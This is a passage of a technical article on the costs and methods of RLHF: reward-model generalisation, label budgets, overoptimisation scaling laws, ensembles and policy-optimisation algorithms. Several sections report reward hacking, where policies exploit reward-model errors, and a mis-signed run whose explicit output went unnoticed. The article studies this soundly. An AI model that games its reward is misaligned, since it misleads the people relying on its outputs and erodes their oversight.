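Cursor satisfies this condition because c is almost zero. HERO's raw-label version satisfies it because N is only 512, and a reward model for a single prompt would have little further use. The saving is worthwhile only if the developer has independent tests that would reveal a bias, or if the labels reflect what the developer wants, which eBay's star ratings did not.

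The labels must also arrive before the policy has changed much. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone looks at the result. Feedback will then be rarer but probably clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

A developer that pays people to judge a general-purpose chatbot is in a much worse position. At $1.30 a label, a reward model would save about $2.5 million in labels on a run the size of Ziegler and colleagues', far more than most reward models cost to train.

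## How does a learned reward model make each judgement go further?

A reward model can score any answer, including those nobody will read, and each human judgement of a single answer slightly adjusts how it scores the others. The number of labels a developer needs therefore depends mainly on how hard people's preferences are to predict, rather than on how many rollouts the optimiser uses.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can lose information contained in the labels but cannot add any, and neither can sampling more answers. How many human judgements a reward model saves therefore depends on how well it generalises to answers that no one has judged. If it is wrong about those answers, the extra rollouts train the policy on the reward model's mistakes.

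### What one comparison changes

A typical reward model for text computes its score in two steps. The pretrained network converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, called a hidden representation. A final layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score r = u · h, where u is the list of weights.

Suppose that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and that training adjusts only u. One gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the score of any third answer, C, by

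Δr(C) = η (1 − P) × h(C) · (h(A) − h(B))

Here η is the step size and P is the probability that the reward model had given to the person's choice. C's score rises if its representation has more in common with A's than with B's. If A is a clear explanation and B is a muddled one, this one comparison can also raise the scores of clear explanations on other subjects, provided the pretrained network represents clarity in much the same way across subjects. If the network doesn't represent clarity at all, the reward model learns very little about it from the comparison.

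In practice, training usually changes the rest of the network too. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that, even then, the effect of one comparison on other answers depends mainly on the answers' hidden representations and less on their exact words.

So the labels mostly have to pick out distinctions that the network already makes, which should take far fewer examples than learning them from scratch. Ziegler and colleagues suggested this might be why their style tasks needed so little data, since earlier research had shown that pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) goes further and uses no human labels. Its reward model is a single layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, and one of its training methods treats a web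 caption as better than an altered version of it. The frozen model limits which features the layer can detect, and the choice of comparisons determines which of those it rewards.

### Judging and producing

Judging can also be easier to learn than producing. Few people could steer a robot's joints through a backflip, but most would recognise one.

Swamy and colleagues looked for this effect in models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained one policy on human comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons. A second policy, starting from the same model as the first, generated 25 summaries of each post, and the researchers used DPO to train it on the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o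 as the judge, the second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the human data.

Their explanation is that a good reward model is simpler than a good policy, so it can be learned more accurately from the same labels. Three results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. When the summaries were only two words long, which made writing one almost as easy as judging it, the advantage of using a reward model shrank to about one point at most. The advantage disappeared when summaries were scored by word overlap with a reference summary, because a model that had learned the reference in order to score summaries could also output it.

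Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They trained a small language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. An ordinary reward model ranked valid routes above invalid ones 98% of the time. A model that used its own answer probabilities as scores did so 99% of the time, although it could not produce a single valid route. Judging routes was clearly easier than producing them, but the second model did not have to learn to produce them before it could judge them. Razin and colleagues think that ordinary reward models generalise better because they rely on hidden representations, while answer probabilities depend more on particular words.

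### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed how much further a learned reward could make human labels go. They trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all of which have a known reward. They hid this reward from the learner, including by blacking out the score on the Atari screen, and used it to measure the learner's progress.

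Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in the simulator, and an optimiser trained it to increase the predicted reward.
2. The system cut pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person to compare.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far, and its updated version went back to the first process.

The optimiser therefore never had to wait for a person. The reward kept changing, however, so the researchers chose policy-gradient methods.

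Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose either clip, call a tie, or say that they couldn't tell, in which case the system discarded the pair. The reward model scored each step, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted the two clips' total scores into a probability P that a person would prefer the first clip. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so they changed P to 0.9P + 0.05. Without this adjustment, one careless answer about two very different clips could distort the scores, because the plain formula gives such a mistake a probability close to zero.

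With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons generated from the true reward, they did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward directly, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. On most tasks, human labels were between half as useful and just as useful as generated ones. On one task they were more useful, because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

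The method had more trouble with Atari games. Each game used 5,500 human comparisons, which often worked about as well as 3,300 generated ones. In *Pong* and *BeamRider*, training on 3,300 generated comparisons matched or came close to training on the true reward. In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, the method improved the policy but never matched the results of training on the true reward. With human labels, it failed to beat the first level of *Qbert*, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, human labels worked better than the true reward because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, while the game rewards only overtaking.

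The researchers then labelled clips themselves to teach behaviours that have no ready-made reward. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an *Enduro* car learned to keep level with traffic from about 1,300.

In an Atari run of 50 million steps, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. The labelling took about five hours, whereas watching the whole run at normal speed would have taken more than 900. The reward models were small networks with no pretraining, so a reward model can generalise without pretrained features when the task is simple enough. The evidence from human labels is weaker than the evidence from generated labels, though, because each result with human labels came from a single run.

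### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method one at a time, using generated labels. Collecting every label at the start of training worked badly because the policy soon reached situations that the early clips had not covered, where the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless identical rallies. They concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback during training, though Ziegler and colleagues later found that early labels were enough for simple changes of style.

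Selecting which pairs of clips to ask people about had mixed results. The full method trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, considered ten times as many pairs as it needed, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers called this selection method a crude approximation, and would have preferred to choose pairs by estimating how much each answer was likely to improve the policy.

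On the robot tasks, comparing clips was much more useful than comparing single frames. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length their answering time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers used the shortest clips in that proportional range.

The researchers also replaced comparisons with the exact total reward for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. They ran two other tests, one with a single reward model instead of three and the other without a standard guard against overfitting, but drew no conclusion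 from either in their discussion.

### A language model with a known reward

Ziegler and colleagues applied the same idea to text in their test with the Amazon review classifier. The true reward was the classifier's log-odds that a passage was positive, and a reward learned from 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices did nearly as well. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times in each condition. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes produced faster progress than the true one.

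The researchers knew the true reward, so they could also estimate the best possible result at a given KL divergence. After 2 million rollouts their policies were still well short of it, and further training closed most of the gap. Improving the policies at that stage took more rollouts, which require no labels.

People preferred text from a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons over text from one trained on the classifier's reward 77% of the time. The classifier could score any number of rollouts, but it was built to recognise positive product reviews, which are not quite the same as cheerful stories.

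Ziegler and colleagues also tried to save computation by using one network as both policy and reward model. This didn't work because the policy had many more rollouts to learn from than the reward model had labels. Keeping the network good at both tasks would have meant training on the same labels many times, which leads to overfitting.

### Errors that the optimiser can exploit

People's random mistakes tend to average out, but a reward model makes the same mistake whenever it meets the same kind of answer, so the policy learns to give that kind of answer. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has the form

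π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that makes the reward model overrate it by 2 points, and all other answers score the same. The best policy under this reward gives flawed answers about 5% of the time if β is 0.5, and 96% of the time if β is 0.2.

A reward model can also learn its labellers' mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models, trained on 60,000 labels, copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the researchers suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, the reward model learned this shortcut and applied it when scoring 2 million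 rollouts.

Using a learned reward model also means that people read far fewer of the outputs. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. Someone scoring every rollout would probably have noticed within the first few batches.

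### Is it still worth saving more labels?

Christiano and colleagues thought they had already reached diminishing returns from reducing the number of labels. An Atari run took about a day and cost about $25 on a rented machine with one Nvidia K80 graphics processor. Five thousand labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Even a method that needed no labels would only have reduced the total from $61 to $25.

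Both prices have changed. In mid-October 2026, a newer Nvidia processor, the H100, rented for $2.74 an hour, according to a transaction index reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A full day would cost $66, though the run might take less than a day because the H100 is much faster than the K80. Five hours of labelling the same clips at $15 an hour would cost $75. The two costs are still similar, so the conclusion still holds.

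The bigger change is in what people judge. An Atari comparison cost about 0.7 cents because it took less than four seconds. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a chatbot sample at $1.30, about 180 times as much. The table shows how much a developer would save if it needed only a tenth as many labels. The chatbot row assumes 5,000 comparisons and a day on eight H100s.

| Training run | Labels | Compute | Total | Total with a tenth of the labels |
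|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2017 prices | $36 | $25 | $61 | $29 |
| Atari, recent prices | $75 | $66 | $141 | $73 |
| Small chatbot, hypothetical | $6,500 | $526 | $7,026 | $1,176 |
| SkyRL-SQL | $60,000 | $360 | $60,360 | $6,360 |

The last row comes from Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, which estimates that the 600 annotated examples for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, cost about $100 each. The examples were training tasks, not comparisons of outputs. The price is a guess, but at a tenth of it the annotations would still have cost about 17 times as much as the compute.

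Zhu and Kang also estimated that in 2024 the main data-labelling companies earned 3.1 times what leading developers spent on compute for their final training runs. That comparison leaves out most of the developers' compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year, only about a tenth of it on final runs. If other developers were similar, labelling cost about a third as much as all research and development compute. Labels can therefore account for most of the cost of a single fine-tuning run but a much smaller share of a laboratory's budget.

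Large savings in labels still seem possible. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports on a method that keeps updating its reward model and chooses its questions carefully. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match conventional training on 200,000. At $1.30 per comparison, that would save at least $234,000. The comparisons came from a simulated rater, so the saving with real people could be smaller. Updating the policy without a reward model did not give competitive results. A simpler version of the method, which also uses a reward model, samples 32 answers for each comparison but shows the rater only two.

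## How many judgements does a reward model need, and how hard can it be optimised?

The quality of a policy trained against a reward model, as people judge it, usually improves for a while and then stalls or falls, even as the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this later stage overoptimisation.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train several summarising policies against the same reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Policies that stayed fairly close to the starting model wrote better summaries than it did. As policies moved further away, labellers liked their summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

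Overoptimisation sets in sooner with fewer labels, for reasons explained in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). With few labels, the reward model makes larger random errors, and optimising the policy for high scores selects for those errors as well as for quality. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances V and E. On average, only V/(V + E) of any gain in score is then a gain in quality. This fraction is half if the variances are equal, and rises to four fifths if more labels cut E to a quarter of V.

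Random error of this kind slows the improvement but can't reverse it. Quality falls because the policy starts to produce answers unlike any that people judged. If longer answers were usually better in the labelled data, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers even when readers find them too long. A smaller set of labels covers fewer situations, so it leaves more of these false rules uncorrected.

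### A large model in place of people

Measuring such curves with human labels would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

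They optimised in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain R followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues link a mainly to random error and b mainly to the false rules that appear on unfamiliar answers. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. It falls back to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-n, halving b doubles the highest gain.

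Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

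With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher true scores and less overoptimisation. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

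The figure of 2,000 is specific to this setting, in which the prompts covered a wide range of instructions. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots needed only 700 comparisons, while Banerjee and colleagues' Qwen model needed about 6,000 just to recover from the damage caused by training with fewer.

### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b change with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gain itself. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest true gain grows roughly as

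√( min(log M, K) )

They derive it from a simple selection problem. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. People have compared M pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or which prompt would come up. The policy sees these comparisons and picks a suitable answer, but its average KL divergence from a policy that knows nothing about the rewards must not exceed K. Its expected gain over that policy is then at most

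σ√( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof establishes two ceilings on the gain, and the lower one applies. For the KL ceiling, a standard inequality from information theory shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The number of answers compared limits how much the policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no evidence about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At best, the policy can find the top answer among about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. The expected maximum of m draws is at most σ√(2 log m), which grows very slowly with m because extreme values are rare.

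A developer can get fairly close to this ceiling by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives their complete ranking, and having the policy choose from the top. Since log √M is half of log M, this guarantees at least about 71% of the ceiling when both budgets are large. The same result holds for labels with random Bradley-Terry errors, though the developer may need many more of them.

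The table shows the data ceiling, in standard deviations of the true reward, when the KL budget is large enough not to matter. The costs assume $1.30 per comparison.

| Comparisons | Cost | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,300 | 3.90 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 4.45 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | $130,000 | 4.94 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.3 million | 5.39 | 4.45 |

If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only 21%, for nearly $1.3 million.

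Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well judgements carry over from one prompt to another. If p is 1, every judgement is useful for every prompt. If p is 0.01, only one judgement in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, and a million comparisons are as useful as 10,000 would be if p were 1. Labels probably carry over well for a narrow task such as cheerful writing, and less well for a general-purpose assistant. The assistant's developer gains less from the same budget but more from enlarging it. With p at 0.01, the hundredfold increase raises the ceiling by 37%.

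### Testing the formula on 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, generated 600 answers to each, and had the gold model compare the answers in pairs, giving 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of the comparisons.

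They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used best-of-n to choose among them. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192. The table shows how well four curves fitted these peaks for ten versions of the smallest reward model. A value of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Gain grows in proportion to | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
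| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but distinguishes less clearly between log M and √(log M). For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the two fitted almost equally well, with log M slightly better when the labels contained errors. For the two larger models with error-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Either way, each extra comparison adds less than the one before.

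The trend also held when random errors reversed 33.6% of the labels, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The gold scores did not follow a perfect bell curve, so the result seems not to depend on that assumption. But each fitted curve had a free starting point and slope, so the test supports the shape of the formula, not the size of the gains in the table above. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the result is little evidence of what more comparisons for the same prompts would do.

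### What the "human" leaves out

In both studies, a model supplied the judgements instead of people. Gao and colleagues note that this leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want, such as a preference for answers that only look correct. Aouad and colleagues made their label errors random, so their test also excludes biases that most labellers share. The gold model and the smaller reward models are all language models and may make some of the same mistakes, so a policy that exploited a shared mistake would appear to be improving.

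People would therefore probably notice a decline sooner than these experiments indicate. Stiennon and colleagues confirmed that quality rises and then falls when real people judge it, but nobody has yet tested the √(log M) formula with human labels. Aouad and colleagues also chose among answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and they leave tests with human labels and with a trained policy to future work.

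### Setting the KL budget

The formula suggests that the KL budget K should grow with log(pM). If K is much smaller, training stops before the policy has used all the information in the labels. If K is much larger, the extra movement brings no gain. In the theory it also does no harm, because the reward model is the best possible estimate given the labels. But a real reward model has false rules that the policy can exploit, so the extra movement risks overoptimisation.

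Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL divergence, K, by log 10, or about 2.3, whatever the value of p. In best-of-n sampling, where K is roughly log n − 1, this means sampling ten times as many answers.

The formula is more useful for adjusting a KL budget than for choosing the first one. If p were 1, the KL ceiling would become the lower one at about 1,500 comparisons for the largest n in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, but the gains followed the data curve up to 300,000. Either p was far below 1 or the comparisons yielded much less than the theoretical maximum. A developer should therefore have people judge outputs at several KL values, find where quality peaks, and use the formula to estimate where the peak will be with more labels. If best-of-n peaks at a KL of 5 with 10,000 comparisons, the search with 100,000 should start around 7.3.

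PPO has to be measured separately. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the highest possible reward at each KL value on two tasks and found that best-of-n came close to it, while PPO fell well short. They also showed that the σ√(2K) ceiling is exact only when rewards are normally distributed.

In Gao and colleagues' setting, strengthening the KL penalty did not get more from the same labels. The policy settled at a lower KL value, but its true score there was the same as it would have been at that value without a penalty. The penalty worked like stopping the run early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

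### Do real pipelines gain from more labels?

Human data show similarly modest returns. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons and found that doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. At $1.30 per comparison, doubling from 32,000 to 64,000 would cost $41,600, and the next doubling would cost twice as much. When trained on all the data, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model began to approach the accuracy of a single person.

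The choice of examples to label matters as well as their number. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on up to 40 solutions to each of 11,000 mathematics questions. For a training set of a given size, more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than fewer questions with more solutions each. Programs can check the answers to these questions, so this is indirect evidence about human preferences, but it suggests spreading a labelling budget over many prompts.

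Improvements in the reward model only partly carried over to the policy. In Hou and colleagues' PPO runs, reward rose steadily over more than 200,000 prompts, while scores on most mathematics and coding tests rose quickly and then levelled off. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. The average improvement was 4.4% at 9 billion parameters and 1.9% at 200 billion. Adding prompts to policy training can even make results worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports worse results when training used 20% or 50% of the newly collected prompts rather than 10%.

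Much larger datasets have helped with only some kinds of judgement. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models of up to 72 billion parameters trained on 15 million preferences from public forums. The models got better at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size grew, and the larger models improved on questions with definite answers. There was no such trend on subjective preferences. Reward models first trained on the forum data still did better after further training on human datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 examples, so the forum data saved some labelling.

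Developers also work hard to discard bad labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) started with 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. People verified some of the data, and language models guided by human preferences extended the work. At $1.30 each, 26 million human comparisons would cost about $34 million.

### Ensembles and pessimistic rewards

A developer who can't afford more labels can train several reward models on the existing labels and be cautious where the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

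Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and a fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.8. Averaging the scores favours the first answer, 3 to 2.8. Using the lowest score instead favours the second, 2.8 to 2, and so does subtracting half the variance from the average, 2.8 to 1. Either change removes the policy's incentive to exploit the flaw that misled the fifth model.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model to label the data and reversed a quarter of the labels. With best-of-n, both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation for n up to 12,500, and ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. The plain average still led to overoptimisation. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced the final score. Ensembles helped at every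 dataset size tested, so their benefit adds to that of more labels. Four or five members were enough, and they required only extra computing.

The three rules are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them all from a single pessimistic reward:

r̃ = −β log E[ e^(−r/β) ]

Here E averages over the possible scores r for one answer, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. r̃ is close to the average score when β is very large and close to the lowest when β is very small. In between, it is approximately the average minus the variance divided by 2β. A developer who weakens the KL penalty should therefore treat disagreement more cautiously.

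Results with human preference data are less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built ensembles of five reward models for several tasks. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model, and to 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining is expensive, however, and the judge in these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. When the researchers used an independent language model as the judge, they saw more overoptimisation in their reinforcement learning runs.

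The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in one human dataset were in list form, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. On another task, summaries doubled in length. All five reward models overvalued these features, so there was no disagreement for the cautious rules to penalise. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward if its members' errors average out to zero, but that shared errors remain.

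*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a reasoning model closer to its starting point during training on stored data can increase exploitation of the reward model when training later continues on new outputs. An ensemble makes better use of the labels a developer already has, but if all its members learned the same error from those labels, people have to judge some of the policy's new answers to correct it.

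## Which algorithm should optimise the policy once a reward model exists?

A single policy update can use a thousand scores or more. Suppose a batch has 64 prompts and the policy answers each one 16 times, giving 1,024 answers to score. If a reward model on one H100 can score 50 answers a second, the batch takes about 20 seconds and costs less than two cents at $2.74 an hour. At $1.30 per human score, the same batch would cost about $1,300, and a run of 1,000 updates would cost $1.3 million.

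Real batches are often larger. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which introduces a tree-search version of PPO, uses 4,096 rollouts per update for each method it compares. Human scores for one such update would cost $5,300.

From these sums, costly labels seem to favour an optimiser that needs few samples, but this depends on how each optimiser uses its scores and on who or what supplies them.

### Leave-one-out REINFORCE

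The leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, RLOO, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. If a prompt has K answers with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other K − 1 rewards) / (K − 1)

and the policy moves along the average of Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x). Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The best answer's rivals average 0.67, so its advantage is 1.33. The two middle answers have an advantage of 0, and the worst has −1.33.

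The baseline for each answer excludes that answer's own reward because, as Lambert explains, a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged only if it does not depend on the answer.

RLOO needs at least two answers per prompt, and two can be enough. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses two in its RLHF experiments. In its basic form, RLOO takes one step on each batch and then discards it, because the formula doesn't correct for answers from an older version of the policy.

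### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has such a correction, so it can take several steps on each batch. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. It then maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the token's advantage and the clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%. PPO raises the probability until it reaches 12%, and then the token stops contributing to the gradient until the next batch. If the advantage is negative, the limit is 8%. The limits apply only to movement in the intended direction. If other tokens' updates have pushed this one the wrong way, PPO still corrects it in full.

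PPO also trains a critic, a second network that takes an unfinished answer and predicts the reward the finished answer will get. This prediction is the baseline, so PPO can work with one answer per prompt and give tokens in the same answer different amounts of credit. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

The critic takes up a lot of memory. According to *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), PPO must hold up to four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the original policy, which the KL penalty requires. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 16 bytes per parameter and running one takes 2. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, PPO needs about 252 gigabytes before it processes any text. Removing the critic reduces this to 140 gigabytes. *Aligning Large Language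 Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this saving as an advantage of REINFORCE.

Taking four steps on each batch would reduce the 1,024 scores per step to 256. At human prices that is still $333 a step.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. It compares each answer with the whole group of answers to the same prompt:

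Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The four answers that scored 2, 1, 1 and 0 now have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If they had scored 1.1, 1, 1 and 0.9 instead, GRPO would give them the same advantages, while RLOO would give them advantages a tenth as large as it did for the original scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation can help when a program checks the answers, because GRPO then gives a large advantage to an attempt that solves a hard problem when the other 15 in a group of 16 fail. A reward model's scores are less precise. A gap of 0.1 points between two answers may be only error, but GRPO would train on it as strongly as on a gap of 1 point. The Dr. GRPO variant skips this division. Lambert shows that multiplying its advantages by K/(K − 1) gives RLOO's advantages, and a change of step size can make up for this constant factor.

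GRPO can reuse a batch only a limited number of times. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, more reuse made the reward rise faster at first, but training became unstable. With eight or more passes over each batch, training collapsed for most of the models tested.

### Which of the three works best?

PPO was the standard choice for RLHF, but it was designed for policies that start out nearly random, where one bad update can be ruinous. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that fine-tuning rarely has this problem, because a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, which makes its gradients less erratic. In their experiments, PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

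GPT-4 was the judge in both tests. On Reddit summaries, RLOO with four answers per prompt won 77.9% of comparisons with reference summaries, and PPO won 67.6%. With a Llama model trained on dialogue, the win rates were 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO. But PPO's answers in the dialogue test averaged only 16 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone wrong.

Later comparisons mostly show smaller differences and no consistent winner:

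- *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports an average of 65.7% for RLOO and 65.3% for GRPO on tests of finding items on a screen.
- *AgentArk* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO under a learned reward model that scores steps of reasoning. PPO was ahead in six of eight settings, but never by more than 0.7 percentage points, and GRPO needed much less computing.
- *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports that plain REINFORCE was the most accurate overall for models that search for information before answering. GRPO's training often collapsed, while PPO's and REINFORCE's did not.

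*AgentArk* is the most relevant of these to RLHF because its reward model makes mistakes, whereas the other two used rewards computed by a program. It suggests that a critic's steadier baseline may help a little when the reward model is unreliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends starting with plain GRPO and predicts that RLOO will be only "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

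Comparing methods on equal numbers of prompts can also mislead. With 16 answers per prompt, GRPO uses 16 times as many rollouts as a method that samples one answer for each of the same prompts, and rollouts are the right unit when every score costs money. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore compares methods with equal numbers of rollouts as well as with equal numbers of prompts.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

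Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged and only selects which of its answers the user sees. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and one answer scores higher than a fraction u of everything the policy might write. Best-of-n returns that answer only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so it becomes n · u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns, and is about 1.8 for n = 16.

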